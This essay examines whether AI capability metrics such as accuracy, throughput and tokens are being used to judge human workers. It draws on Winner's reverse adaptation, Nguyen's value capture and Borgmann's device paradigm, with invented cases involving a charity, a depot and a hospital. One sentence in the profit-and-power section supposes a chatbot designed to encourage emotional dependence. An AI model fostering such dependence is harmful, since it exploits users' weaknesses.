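# When measures of AI performance are used to judge human work and worth

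## What does it mean to judge people by the measures used for AI?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) describe their systems with numbers, such as the share of questions a system answers correctly, the seconds it takes, the documents it processes in an hour and the price per document. A capability metric is a number of this kind that measures how well an AI system performs. Some writers argue that these metrics are spreading from machines to people, so that employers, officials and perhaps people in general now judge human beings by standards suited to machines. Others reply that managers timed and counted human work long before AI existed, and that these measures were later applied to machines. In this report, "transfer" means judging people by a measure that was devised for machines or that machines made prominent, as the first group alleges is happening.

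Varun Grover, a professor of information systems at the University of Arkansas, calls this change the "benchmark inversion". In *Quick Thoughts on the Benchmark Inversion in AI*, he argues that researchers judged AI against human performance for decades, but that once a system outperforms people at a task, an organisation begins to ask "whether a human can justify replacing an AI". His follow-up, *Quick Thoughts on Humans Out of the AI Loop*, places the inversion on a timeline that runs from human dominance, to a period in which people must show what they add, to one starting in about 2036 in which AI working alone outperforms even people working with AI. Grover calls the dates somewhat speculative, and neither essay names an employer that has made the switch, so both are best read as clear statements of a claim that still needs evidence.

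The software researcher Martin Monperrus makes a similar reversal. Computer scientists used to call a program "human-competitive" if its results matched an expert's; Monperrus now asks at which tasks a human is "AI-competitive". People do better in his comparison than one might expect. He counts in tokens, the small units of text by which developers measure and bill language model use, and estimates that a person who skims a long report for its main point uses the equivalent of a few hundred. An AI agent may read every page and use far more.

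### The measures

Most capability metrics come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that researchers also take the tasks to represent some wider ability, though a system may do well on the tasks without having that ability.

Accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right. Speed is how long it takes to do one task, and throughput is how much work it completes per unit of time. Throughput can rise while speed stays the same. If a system takes a minute to summarise a document, a thousand copies running at once still take a minute per document, but together they summarise a thousand documents a minute. A clerk can't be copied, so the result of comparing a clerk's throughput with a system's depends partly on how many copies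 someone chose to run.

Cost per task is spending divided by tasks completed, so it depends on what counts as spending. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) examines a widely repeated claim that AI models do professional tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. The claim includes only the cost of running the model and leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the output and fitting it into later work. A professional's salary already covers much of this.

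Reliability is harder to define, and people often confuse it with accuracy. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of tasks, and each result is independent of the others. Its chance of completing two tasks in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and its chance of completing eight is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Despite its high accuracy, it will more often than not fail somewhere in an eight-step job. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a system that rebooks flights with 70% success. It handles three requests without a failure only 34.3% of the time. But if it gets three tries at one request, it succeeds at least once about 97% of the time, which makes the same system look excellent.

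Accuracy also leaves out the pattern of failures. Suppose a patchy system handles nine kinds of request perfectly and always fails the tenth, while an erratic system has a 90% chance of success on every request. If the ten kinds are equally common, both systems are 90% accurate. But if each request is run eight times, the patchy system succeeds on all eight runs for 90% of requests, and the erratic one for about 43%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the share of tasks that succeed on every repeated run as the direct measure of reliability. An office can work around the patchy system by sending the tenth kind of request to somebody else, but it can't do this with the erratic one, because any request might fail.

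In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow a broader notion of reliability from aviation and nuclear engineering. It covers consistency across runs, robustness to a reworded instruction or a faulty tool, predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its success) and limits on the damage when it fails. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. They used only two benchmarks, but that is enough to show that accuracy can rise without much change in reliability. A manager who calls a colleague reliable usually means something different, that she turns up, keeps her word and admits when a task is beyond her. Of the four engineering properties, only predictability comes close to this meaning.

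A human baseline is the score people get on a benchmark, which researchers report for comparison with the machine's. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) says human performance is often the field's primary yardstick, and argues against using it that way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions and tools as the machine, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. But an audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text found that only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for the people taking part. A model that beats a human baseline has outperformed only the particular people in the sample, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) traces some of the contradictory headlines about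 AI and human ability to differences in who took the test and which tasks it contained.

### Algorithmic management and Goodhart's law

Employers often use software to measure workers. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, reward or discipline them. The OECD study *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it to include any software that takes over all or part of a human manager's tasks. A companion brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, lists 15 uses, including tracking work speed, setting targets and keeping a leaderboard. None of these uses requires AI, and a program that counts keystrokes qualifies, so the spread of algorithmic management is not by itself evidence that employers have borrowed anything from how AI is measured.

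Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when governments tried to use them to guide policy. The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper *‘Improving ratings’*, on the auditing of British universities. One of her examples was the degree class, which distinguishes less between students the more everybody expects a good one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks. Developers may train a system on public data that happens to include the test questions, report only the flattering results, or tune the system to please its raters, and the score then increasingly reflects these efforts. Comparisons with people also become less reliable, because the system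 may have been trained on the questions, while the people in the human baseline probably had not seen them before.

### Four things a judgement can be about

Suppose someone says that a machine has beaten a translator. They could be talking about one piece of work, such as a contract on which the translator made two errors and the machine made one. Anyone who reads both languages can check that.

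The judgment could concern the translator's performance over months or years, for which one contract is weak evidence. A fair assessment would have to allow for difficult texts, bad source material, and help she gave colleagues that shows up only in their output.

A judgment about a translator could concern her economic value, roughly what others will pay for her work. This depends on her rivals as much as on her. If a machine halves the market price of translation, her economic value falls even though she translates as well as she did last year.

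Or it could concern her moral worth, the standing she has simply as a person. Moral worth differs from economic value and from social esteem, the admiration a translator may win for skilled work. As ordinarily understood, a bad week or retirement does not reduce her moral worth.

Most of the confusion in this subject comes from moving between these four without justifying the step. Each step needs an extra premise. Moving from the contract to her performance requires that the contract was typical. Moving from performance to economic value requires that buyers want this kind of performance and cannot get it more cheaply. Moving from economic value to moral worth requires that people matter in proportion to what they can sell. That premise is easier to leave unstated, because hardly anyone would assert it if asked.

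Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, an article on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's book of that name, quotes her prediction of a refrain that moves from performance to worth. In it, humans are "slower, weaker, less reliable" than AI and, by the end of the list, "less valuable". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor objects to the word "superhuman" on related grounds, arguing that such talk erases what is most important about being human. Grover moves from performance to worth in more steps. He starts with performance on tasks, then turns to whether an organisation will keep paying for a person, and finally asks whether organisations will treat dignity as a "conditional variable". He plainly dislikes the prospect, but he doesn't explain why a firm that stops hiring people for a task would also stop respecting them.

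That gap doesn't refute him, because people can act on a bad inference. Those who lose their economic value may find that others treat them as mattering less. Whether this happens is an empirical question that no definition of moral worth can settle.

### Three tests

Three tests help to sort cases of real transfer from cases that merely resemble it.

**Source.** A measure meets this criterion if it was devised for machines or became prominent through its use on them. Tokens clearly qualify, since nobody rated an employee's reading in tokens before language models. It is doubtful whether most other measures do. The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a mark cut in a surface as a reference point for heights. Businesses and public bodies also use benchmarking to compare their performance, as Eriksson and colleagues note. Some tests were used on people before they were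 used on machines. *Position* (2025), a paper against scoring AI on human tests, lists school exams, intelligence tests and personality inventories among those that researchers now routinely give to language models. An employer who gives job applicants an intelligence test is therefore not using a measure that came from AI.

Some cases are hard to classify because the unit of measurement is old but the required level is new. Grover's inversion is clearly one of them. A translation agency, for example, may have counted pages per day for decades and then set its quota by what a machine produces. It seems right to count this as transfer, provided there is evidence that the machine's output set the level, since employers raise quotas for many other reasons.

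A measure meets the **use** test if someone applies it to people with consequences for them, which might involve pay, a job, a university place or a benefit. Human baselines generally fail this test. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers timed skilled professionals on programming and related work, but they did so to grade AI systems. Typing speed also fails if a firm logs it but never consults the log. The distinction matters because monitoring people is more common than acting on what the software records. In the European countries the OECD surveyed, 67% of managers said their firms had monitoring tools and 35% said they had tools for evaluating workers. Across all six countries in the survey, only 14% reported tools that sanction poor performance.

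**Displacement** occurs when judges drop the ends that used to guide them. The philosopher Langdon Winner calls this reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to fit the technical means available. A clinic that starts timing its appointments but still asks whether patients recover has gained information without displacing its purpose. Displacement also differs from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target. A clinic can time its appointments accurately and forget about recovery, or care about recovery as much as ever while its staff falsify the times. Organisations rarely announce that they have abandoned an aim, so their stated aims are poor evidence either way. Better evidence comes from seeing which prevailed in decisions where the number and the old purpose favoured different choices.

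An invented case passes all three tests. A housing charity employs advisers to help tenants who face eviction, and its supervisors have always judged advisers by whether the tenants kept their homes. The charity then buys an AI system that reports tokens per closed case. Its director has the advisers' letters and notes converted into tokens too, and ends the contracts of the quarter of advisers who use the most. One adviser loses her job even though her long letters to a stubborn landlord saved a tenancy. Nobody checks what the letters achieved. The unit came from machines, people lost their jobs because of it, and the director did not consider whether tenants kept their homes.

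In 1985, a hypothetical parcel depot began paying its sorters by the number of parcels they handled in an hour and dismissing the slowest. It had praised sorters for setting damaged boxes aside, but stopped when it introduced the hourly count. In 2026, the depot installs AI software that displays the same count and threshold on a screen above each bench. The depot passes the use test and the displacement test, and the sorters may have every reason to complain. But it fails the source test, because the count and threshold date from 1985 and the slowest sorters would still lose their jobs if the depot removed the software.

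## What is reverse adaptation, and how does it move technical standards into the rest of life?

An organisation can stop pursuing a purpose, such as keeping tenants in their homes, without anyone deciding to give it up. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) tries to explain how this happens. He starts from the ordinary view of tools, in which somebody wants a result, compares the ways of getting it, uses the best one and judges the outcome against the original aim. A person putting up a shelf might compare nails with screws, but choosing screws doesn't change what the shelf is for.

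Winner argues that this sequence is the exception in a society of large technical systems. Hardly anyone follows a process from its design to its result. Employees work on one stage in the middle, and consumers enjoy the product without having helped to choose how it works. Albert Borgmann's device paradigm also describes the consumers' situation.

Reverse adaptation happens when people change their aims to suit their tools. A factory worker who learns to keep up with an assembly line has changed her behaviour, but she may still want the same things from life. If she comes to think that faster is always better, and grows impatient with long meals and slow conversations, her aims have changed too. Winner accepts efficiency, speed and precise measurement in technical work, but he objects when people pursue them for their own sake in areas of life where they would once have seemed out of place.

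Winner's example is the fashion for speed-reading courses, which promised more words per minute and better comprehension. Reading can be valuable in many ways, and Winner complains that the courses considered only how much information a reader takes in per minute. Nietzsche advised readers to go for a walk and think about what they had found insightful, which would be wasted time by the courses' standard.

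The example works better as an illustration than as evidence, because someone might take a course to get through reports at work and still read poems slowly at home. Reverse adaptation would occur if she began to hurry through the poems too, or gave them up because they took too long. Winner doesn't say how often this happened.

### How the standards spread

Winner describes two mechanisms. One is psychological, and he takes it from Kenneth Keniston, a social scientist who studied alienated young people. Keniston thought that schools and employers demanded so much problem-solving, measurement and self-control that this side of the personality came to dominate play, fantasy and feeling. On this account, people apply technical standards to themselves outside work without anyone enforcing them. Keniston's idea is plausible, but studies of alienated youth are weak evidence about everyone else.

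The other mechanism is that institutions can arrange a choice so that only instrumental concerns, meaning concerns about how well a method works, affect the result. This doesn't require anyone to change their values. Suppose a hospital committee is choosing between two scanners, and its form asks for the price, the image quality and the number of scans per day. A doctor who suspects that the hospital already scans too many patients has nowhere on the form to say so. Even if every member of the committee privately agreed with her, the hospital would still buy a scanner.

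Much of this second mechanism comes from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who used the word "technique" for organised, efficient methods of every kind, including administration and advertising. *Autonomous Technology* explains his argument that people start with aims such as happiness or justice, assume that everyone knows what these words mean, and so stop discussing them and look for better methods. As the methods improve, institutions spend more of their attention choosing between them and gradually lose the ability to reconsider their own purpose. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom Mars Hill Audio quotes alongside Winner, described the result as a double exchange, in which things that people once valued for themselves now have to be useful for something else, while know-how becomes valuable in itself.

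Winner adds that general aims turn into demands for particular equipment. Someone who wants to travel comes to want a car, and because a car is of little use without roads, fuel and mechanics, they end up supporting the whole network.

### Techniques of measurement

Institutions need further techniques to measure how well their methods are working. Winner argues that these techniques are never neutral. Each one registers some factors and excludes others, and people must meet its requirements before they can be evaluated at all.

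Winner's point differs from Goodhart's law, which concerns measures that stop working well once people aim at them. His point applies even to people who have no interest in a high score. A gifted student who refuses to put her answers in the form a test requires gets no credit for what she knows, even if she and the examiners are entirely honest.

Winner's example is the standardised testing of American school-leavers in the 1970s. A computer scored the tests, so they could assess only what students could express by pencilling in squares during a four-hour exam, which excluded writing. Universities relied on the scores, and Winner reports that many students spent much of their final year practising for the tests. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the College Board, which ran the exams, didn't require it. Students would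 then write worse, and the scores wouldn't show the decline. Winner calls such measurement "purely self-fulfilling", since schools come to produce the kind of student the test can measure.

He offers an official's remark and a widespread worry as evidence, but no figures on how well students wrote. Nor does the case show that students' values changed. They needed the scores to get into university, and many may have resented this. *AI assessment changes human behavior* describes psychological research on other assessments in which people also present themselves strategically. It says they are most likely to do so when they think they know what the assessor is measuring and what behaviour will score well. A job applicant can do this for an hour and then go back to behaving as she usually does. Reverse adaptation also requires her to start valuing what the assessor was looking for.

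Tests of AI systems also miss some things. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tasks to 22 AI models. When answers were judged one at a time, the models did as well as people, but the models' answers were much more alike than people's. A judge who scores each answer separately cannot notice this. An editor who chose writers by such scores would have no reason to prefer one who wrote unlike everybody else. The paper argues more broadly, much as Winner does, that people have to remake a practice before they can apply a metric to it from a distance, and that they then tend to organise the practice around the metric.

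### Systems that control their own ends

Winner also uses the term on a larger scale, for organisations that try to control the purposes they are supposed to serve. Customers, voters and legislators are supposed to set the purposes of a power company or a space agency. The organisation may try to control them because these people might change their minds, which is a serious risk when it has expensive equipment and thousands of staff.

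Winner lists five ways of doing this. An organisation can control its markets, for instance by buying its suppliers, or gain influence over the agencies that regulate it. It can look for a new mission once it has completed the old one, as he thinks NASA did after the Moon landings, when it proposed one project after another to keep its team together. It can also stimulate the needs it serves, or announce a threat or a shortage that only its own growth can fix. Power companies did both, advertising luxury electrical appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

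These cases are quite unlike the school tests, where a student who comes to care only about her score has changed her own ends. An executive who persuades Congress to buy an unnecessary aircraft may be acting deliberately, without having come to value speed or efficiency for their own sake. Successful lobbying is therefore poor evidence that people are judging one another by technical standards.

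When Winner says that a "system" wants or decides something, he means a large combination of people and equipment in which people think and act throughout. He explicitly denies that machines run themselves. In his comparison with a car, a driver is still at the wheel, but the relationship between driver and car is not the one we expect. The book is about how technology constrains human freedom, as the philosopher Alfred Nordmann explains in a response to one of Winner's lectures, and its title does not refer to vehicles that drive themselves.

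The book also accepts that economic forces matter, citing Jacob Schmookler's finding that markets have strongly influenced which inventions people develop. Winner says only that these forces may not be decisive. He argues that large systems can control their own ends, contrary to what the ordinary picture of tools leads us to expect. He doesn't claim that they always do, or that it is inherently wrong when they do.

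Ellul goes further and says that people no longer really choose between techniques but only register which one is most efficient, which a machine could do just as well. Winner calls this one of the most unsettling arguments in Ellul's book. Winner's own version is more cautious. He says that people could in principle keep technical standards out of the rest of their lives, though it might take heroic efforts.

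### Value capture

Winner says a lot about how technical standards spread but little about why people would find them attractive. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives a better answer. He begins with two friends of a relative, John and Shelley, who wore step counters on a European holiday. They skipped the opera because it involved too little walking and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they followed the step count because it was clearer than anything competing with it, without ever deciding that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

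Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit version of some value, typically simplified or numerical. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant area, and they haven't adapted it to their own circumstances. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he summarized this as "the simplified version takes over".

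Many people use numbers without being captured by them. Someone might count her steps for three months, ask whether she feels any healthier, and throw the counter away if she doesn't. She is still judging the counter by her own idea of health. Nguyen contrasts this with what he calls application capture, in which people describe their values as they did before but rely on a metric to judge whether they have lived up to them. An academic may sincerely say that he cares about truth and still judge each of his articles by how often others cite it. If application capture is common, surveys that ask people what they value will miss a lot of it.

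Nguyen's main case comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings in *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, law schools had different missions, and some concentrated on serving their local communities. Afterwards, a school that kept to an unusual mission usually fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Nguyen accepts that administrators may have responded to these incentives without changing their own values. But he thinks the rankings captured many students' values, because most students seemed to care about a school's rank for its own sake.

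His explanation for the appeal of numbers is partly psychological and partly social. People tend to believe what they can process easily, and numbers are very familiar. Clear goals are also pleasant to pursue, as they are in games. Numbers also make choices easier to justify to others. A student who chooses the ninth-ranked school over the thirtieth can explain why to anyone in a sentence, but if she prefers the thirtieth because of its teachers and the kind of lawyer she hopes to become, she has to explain much more.

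Nguyen argues that institutions have an innocent reason to prefer simple measures, because they need information that people who know little about the local situation can understand. A well-meaning charity needs such information as much as a ruthless company does. In an example Nguyen takes from the historian Theodore Porter, English land was once measured in hides, a hide being enough land to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only people who knew the area could say how big it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can administer it, but the official can't tell from the acreage whether the land could support a family.

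In his later book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores make games enjoyable and institutions so often rigid. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he thinks scoring in games creates conditions for players to solve problems creatively. The book opens with his own case, which a 99% Invisible podcast episode, also called *The Score*, retells. Nobody told him to care about rankings in philosophy, but his colleagues talked as though rank were the same as success. He came to assume it too, until he was so bored by his own work that he nearly left the profession. Both of Winner's mechanisms seem to have been involved, since the way his colleagues discussed success left little room for anything else, and he then adopted their standard.

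The two theories cover different cases. Law school rank isn't a technical standard like speed or efficiency, so a student can be captured by it without the spillover that Winner describes. Winner worries that technical values have spread beyond their proper place, while Nguyen worries that standard values fit individuals badly. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the usual difficulty scale and was miserable. He was much happier once he decided to climb as gracefully as he could. He still thinks some projects, such as raising vaccination rates, need a shared target.

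### Is the theory determinist?

Most scholars of technology now reject determinism, the view that technology develops along its own path and society has to follow. They emphasise the people and groups who shape technology. Winner's own example seems to support them. If teachers were right that schools would value writing only if the College Board tested it, then the Board could have changed what schools did by choosing to test writing.

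Winner can reply that he never called the process necessary. But he also writes that it is hard to see how things could turn out otherwise in the long run, which is closer to determinism than his disclaimers suggest. He answered the critics more directly in a later essay, which the historian G. Pascal Zachary discusses in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). In his essay, Winner says that his critics' methods help to reconstruct past choices but are of little help with present ones, and that the critics overlook how many people outside universities believe they must scramble to keep up with technology. Zachary finds the same belief in a 2025 lecture on AI by the US senator Bernie Sanders.

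Even if determinism is false, its popularity could make reverse adaptation more common. A manager who believes that her staff must match the pace of machines may lower her standards of care so that they can keep up, even if no competitor or customer is forcing her to. The theory is more convincing as an account of what people tend to do when they think they have no alternative.

### Do profit and power explain the same facts?

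A warehouse owner who makes packers work faster usually earns more, so profit can explain why he does it without a theory of changing ends. The philosopher Joseph Pitt made a blunter version of this objection, saying that people who fear technology "really fear men" (quoted in Shrader-Frechette, 2000, *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*).

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) combines the two explanations. It applies reverse adaptation to AI and adds the philosopher Joseph Heath's argument that organisations can plan far more thoroughly than individuals, and so tend to win when the interests of the two conflict. Examples include junk food and social media, which companies design to exploit human weaknesses. A chatbot that encourages emotional dependence could work the same way.

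Profit and power do explain many of Winner's cases. They account for nearly all of the organisations that control their own ends, and for much of what happens when an employer or a university decides which considerations count. They are weaker explanations of why people keep pursuing a measure when nobody rewards them for it. The maker of a step counter profits from selling it, but that doesn't explain why John and Shelley missed the opera. Nguyen takes a political example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations published its ranking of countries by human development with a long warning that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments became deeply invested in their positions anyway, although no concrete reward depended on them. Prestige may have been reward enough, so this case is less clear than John and Shelley's. Nguyen also points out that a fully socialist bureaucracy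 could capture people's values, which suggests that the profit motive isn't the whole explanation.

### Could anything refute it?

Pitt also accused Winner of being ideological and of failing to back up his claims. Shrader-Frechette answers that Pitt's definition of ideology would cover any view that relies on moral norms. She adds that Pitt gives no citations for his own claims about nuclear power in the pages where he criticises Winner's. She may be right on both points, but Winner still left out the evidence for his claims.

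The worry about evidence is serious because Winner allows that people sometimes do choose their ends first and then find the means, so no single case can refute him. His definition is also very broad. Before insulin, doctors treating a child with type 1 diabetes could hope to prolong the child's life only briefly. Once insulin was available, they began to aim for a long and fairly ordinary life. This fits his definition, since they adjusted their ends to the available means, but nobody thinks they were wrong to do so.

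This case differs from the school tests because the doctors still cared about everything they had cared about before. Reverse adaptation is a fault when people neglect an earlier aim that still matters. A researcher can check the theory one case at a time with the displacement test. If people usually followed the original aim when the measure favored a different choice, there was no reverse adaptation in that case. If most cases turned out this way, the theory would fail as a general account of modern life.

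### Predictions about AI metrics

If Winner is right, measures such as speed and cost per task should spread into activities where people used to think them inappropriate. A hospice that began to judge its chaplains by conversations per hour would be much better evidence for his view than a parcel company that counts parcels per hour.

Winner's theory also predicts that people will reshape their work so that others can measure it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that benchmarks partly construct the abilities they are supposed to reveal, because somebody has to choose the tasks, and that these choices later come to seem natural. A law firm comparing its paralegals with an AI system would also have to choose tasks. It would need short ones with answers that someone could mark, so it would probably leave out calming an anxious client. If Winner is right, the paralegals would then spend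 less time with anxious clients, and the firm would eventually stop regarding this as part of the job.

If the firm drops the comparison, the paralegals should go back to their clients fairly soon if they were only responding to incentives, but would keep hurrying with no one measuring them if they had come to share the firm's standard.

The theory doesn't require the standards to come from machines, so it also covers the parcel depot that started counting in 1985. Even AI benchmarks have bureaucratic origins. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* says that benchmarking entered machine learning because government funders wanted to know what they were getting for their grants.

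Winner's account of large systems suggests that a company with heavy spending on AI tools has a reason to treat their use as an achievement. It might reward employees for using them whether or not the work improves.

Standards could also fall without anyone coming to prefer lower ones. In Hila's model, each person may find it sensible to rely on AI and check its output lightly, even though everyone would be better off if they all checked carefully. Common standards of accuracy then decline, and the habit becomes hard to reverse. Hila argues that shared rules can prevent this, so offices that agree on how much to check should maintain their standards better than offices that leave it to each employee.

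## What is the device paradigm, and what does it hide about work?

Winner asked how technology affects people's aims. Albert Borgmann, a philosopher at the University of Montana, was more interested in the effort, skill and companionship that used to go into achieving them. His main book on technology, *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), sets out the device paradigm, a pattern in which a product becomes easy to get while the process behind it becomes hidden.

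### Things and devices

People expect technology to free them from toil and enrich their lives. In the chapter *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, Borgmann (1984) argues that it does so by making goods available, which means instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe and easy. By this standard, warmth was not available in Montana a century earlier. Somebody had to split logs and light the stove before the house warmed up. Some rooms, the sleighs and many of the shops stayed cold. The fire could burn a child or burn down the house, and keeping it going took skill and constant attention.

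Borgmann describes a family heating its house with a wood stove. The father cut the wood, the children filled the firebox and the mother built the fire, so each of them had a place in the household through this work. He calls such an object a thing, meaning that it is inseparable from its surroundings and from what people do with it. A central heating plant is a device because it supplies only warmth. Warmth is its commodity, or what the device is for, and the boiler, pipes and fuel are its machinery.

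Engineers can change the machinery completely without changing the commodity. Nobody is confused when a quartz watch replaces a spring-driven one. The machinery also tends to shrink or disappear as the commodity becomes more prominent. Borgmann doesn't think better education would solve this. A householder who studied engineering would understand her boiler, but she still wouldn't tend it every day or learn anything from it about the people who made it.

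A "commodity" here is something that reaches people with no sign of its origins, not simply something for sale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* explains the difference with food. A farmers' market sells vegetables, but shoppers can see where they come from and who grew them. Someone buying a burger from a drive-through window can't see either.

Borgmann's alternative to a life full of devices is a life organised around focal things and practices. *Focus* is the Latin word for a hearth, and a focal thing brings people together and holds their attention as a hearth did. Focal practices are the regular activities that sustain such things, and his examples include running, making music and cooking shared meals. They often involve tedium and discomfort, and Borgmann denies that a device could replace them by producing the same feelings. He imagines a jogger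 considering a job far from her mountain trails. The employer offers her a perfect simulator of them. He thinks she would lose something even if every sensation were the same, because she could switch the simulated mountains off whenever she liked.

Borgmann doesn't want to abolish devices. He distinguishes bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as making dinner for friends. From about 1850 to 1950, technology mostly relieved people of bad burdens, but he thinks its aims have since become increasingly frivolous.

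### Labour

Borgmann argues that machinery can stay hidden even from people who deal with it all day at work. Working with it does not generally make it familiar, because labour has itself been "transformed according to the paradigm of the device". He says that even among professional programmers, many and perhaps most don't understand the machinery of the computers they program.

His longest example is a wheelwright's shop in England, which its last owner, George Sturt, described in a memoir. The wheelwrights knew the soil of each farm, the slope of the local hills and the strength of the horses, and they shaped their wagons to suit, often to a sixteenth of an inch. Machines then made the work "far more sure in its results" and less interesting. Wages rose, but Sturt thought no wage could buy back the satisfaction the men had lost in becoming machine "hands".

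Sturt is a good witness to what wheelwrights knew, but he was their employer. The men might have disagreed with his report of "kindly feeling" between master and men, which Borgmann repeats, and with Borgmann's further claim that the old village had no classes with opposed economic interests.

Marxists explain such changes differently. According to *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), craft workers were hard to replace because they had knowledge that managers lacked. Once machines set the pace and defined the tasks, workers became interchangeable and lost bargaining power. Borgmann says in a note that the splitting of life into machinery and commodity is more central to modern society than the buying and selling of labour. Both accounts could be true. The Marxist one explains why an owner would want replaceable workers, and Borgmann's explains why customers seldom ask about those workers.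 His also applies to a charity with no owner to enrich, if its donors see only the results.

### A nurse as a device

All the devices in Borgmann's chapter are objects, so applying his scheme to a person extends it. In the extended scheme, a worker's output is the commodity and the worker is part of the machinery. Anyone or anything that supplies the same output, such as a colleague, a contractor or an AI system, can then replace the worker.

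Borgmann's marks of availability resemble some of the capability metrics. Instantaneous service requires speed, ubiquitous service requires high throughput, and safe service requires accuracy and reliability. Ease has no standard metric, though a manager would probably call a service easy if it needed little supervision. Borgmann's list omits cost, which may be what an employer cares about most.

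Devices also spare people from dealing with one another. Borgmann points out that a feudal lord always had to reckon with his servants' moods, disobedience and illnesses, while the owner of a boiler has no such worries. A manager who knows her staff only through their output is spared some of these worries too, although the staff still have moods and fall ill.

A hypothetical hospital records how many seconds nurses take to reach a patient who presses the call button, and ranks them by their average. One night, a nurse reaches an elderly man 40 seconds after he rings for water. She notices that his breathing has changed and calls a doctor. He is frightened, so she sits with him for ten minutes, and a woman down the corridor waits six minutes for somebody to come.

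The score shows:

- that the man waited 40 seconds and the woman waited six minutes
- whether waits are longer at night or on particular wards
- how the nurse's average compares with her colleagues'.

It leaves out:

- the change in the man's breathing, and the fact that she noticed it
- his fear, and her reason for staying
- the patients who never rang because she had already brought them what they needed
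- whether the woman came to any harm by waiting.

The ranking may even count against a nurse who anticipates what patients want. Her patients no longer call about easy things, and the calls that remain are more likely to come while she is busy with something difficult.

The score is still worth having, since a patient who has fallen needs help quickly. Before the hospital installed the system, its managers may have known almost nothing about the night shift. The score hides the rest of the nurse's work only if the managers stop learning about it in other ways, such as by talking to nurses or patients.

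*Expectations of new technologies in nursing care among hospital patients in Germany*, an interview study, divides nursing into physical, emotional, cognitive and organisational work. A response time measures how soon some of this work begins, not how well the nurse does it. The study also found that patients judged a technology by how staff used it. They expected benefits from technology that supported care, but were critical of technology that would replace a nurse's way of caring with a mechanical routine.

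The analogy with central heating doesn't fully fit nursing. The person who enjoys the warmth doesn't see the boiler, but the patient does see the nurse. The manager reading the ranking doesn't see the nurse, and so may regard the nurse as machinery while the patient still sees a person. A call-centre agent is closer to Borgmann's model, because the caller hears only a voice and will probably never speak to the same agent again.

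*Electronic health records, the device paradigm, and the need for engagement* applies the paradigm to medical records and emphasises that a device supplies a good separately from the context in which people used to obtain it. The ranking of response times also leaves out context, so forty seconds looks the same whether the ward was quiet or two nurses were off sick.

Borgmann's example of the watches suggests a way to check whether a workplace fits the pattern. Suppose the hospital could replace the nurse with a machine that reached every bed in ten seconds and fetched whatever the patient asked for. If the managers thought nothing had been lost, they had wanted only a quick response from her. If they hesitated, they still valued something the score didn't measure.

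### How the theory differs from Winner's

Winner predicts that technical standards such as speed will spread into areas where they don't belong, while Borgmann predicts that the process, and whatever was good about it, will stop counting. They disagree less about aims than they seem to. Winner thinks people change their aims to fit their tools, and Borgmann says that a device's purpose stays fairly constant as its machinery changes. People had many uses for a hearth, and central heating kept only one of them. That was a large change of aim, but the aim has since stayed the same through several generations of boilers.

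A workplace can fit one theory without fitting the other. Suppose a hospice times its nurses' conversations with patients, rates their tone of voice and reviews the figures with them weekly. The managers pay close attention to the process, contrary to Borgmann's prediction, but they judge it by the standards Winner was worried about. Now suppose a publisher gives a translator as long as she wants and never counts her pages. It asks only for a good text and would readily accept an equally good one from a machine. Winner's worry about the spread of speed and efficiency doesn't apply here, but Borgmann's theory does, because the publisher values the years she has spent getting to know the author only for what they add to the text.

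This matters when someone tries to fix the problem. A hospital that regretted ignoring its nurses' conversations might start measuring those conversations. That would answer Borgmann's complaint by making part of the hidden process visible again, but it would also confirm Winner's prediction.

### Is there one essence of technology?

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg accuses Borgmann of essentialism, the mistake of using a few abstract features to explain something that varies through history. In his book *Questioning Technology*, Feenberg names Borgmann as an influential essentialist, alongside Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He says in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* that it is unclear whether Borgmann objects to technology itself or only to modern attitudes towards it. Feenberg adds that if Borgmann objects to technology itself, the criticism is too broad to help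 anyone design something better.

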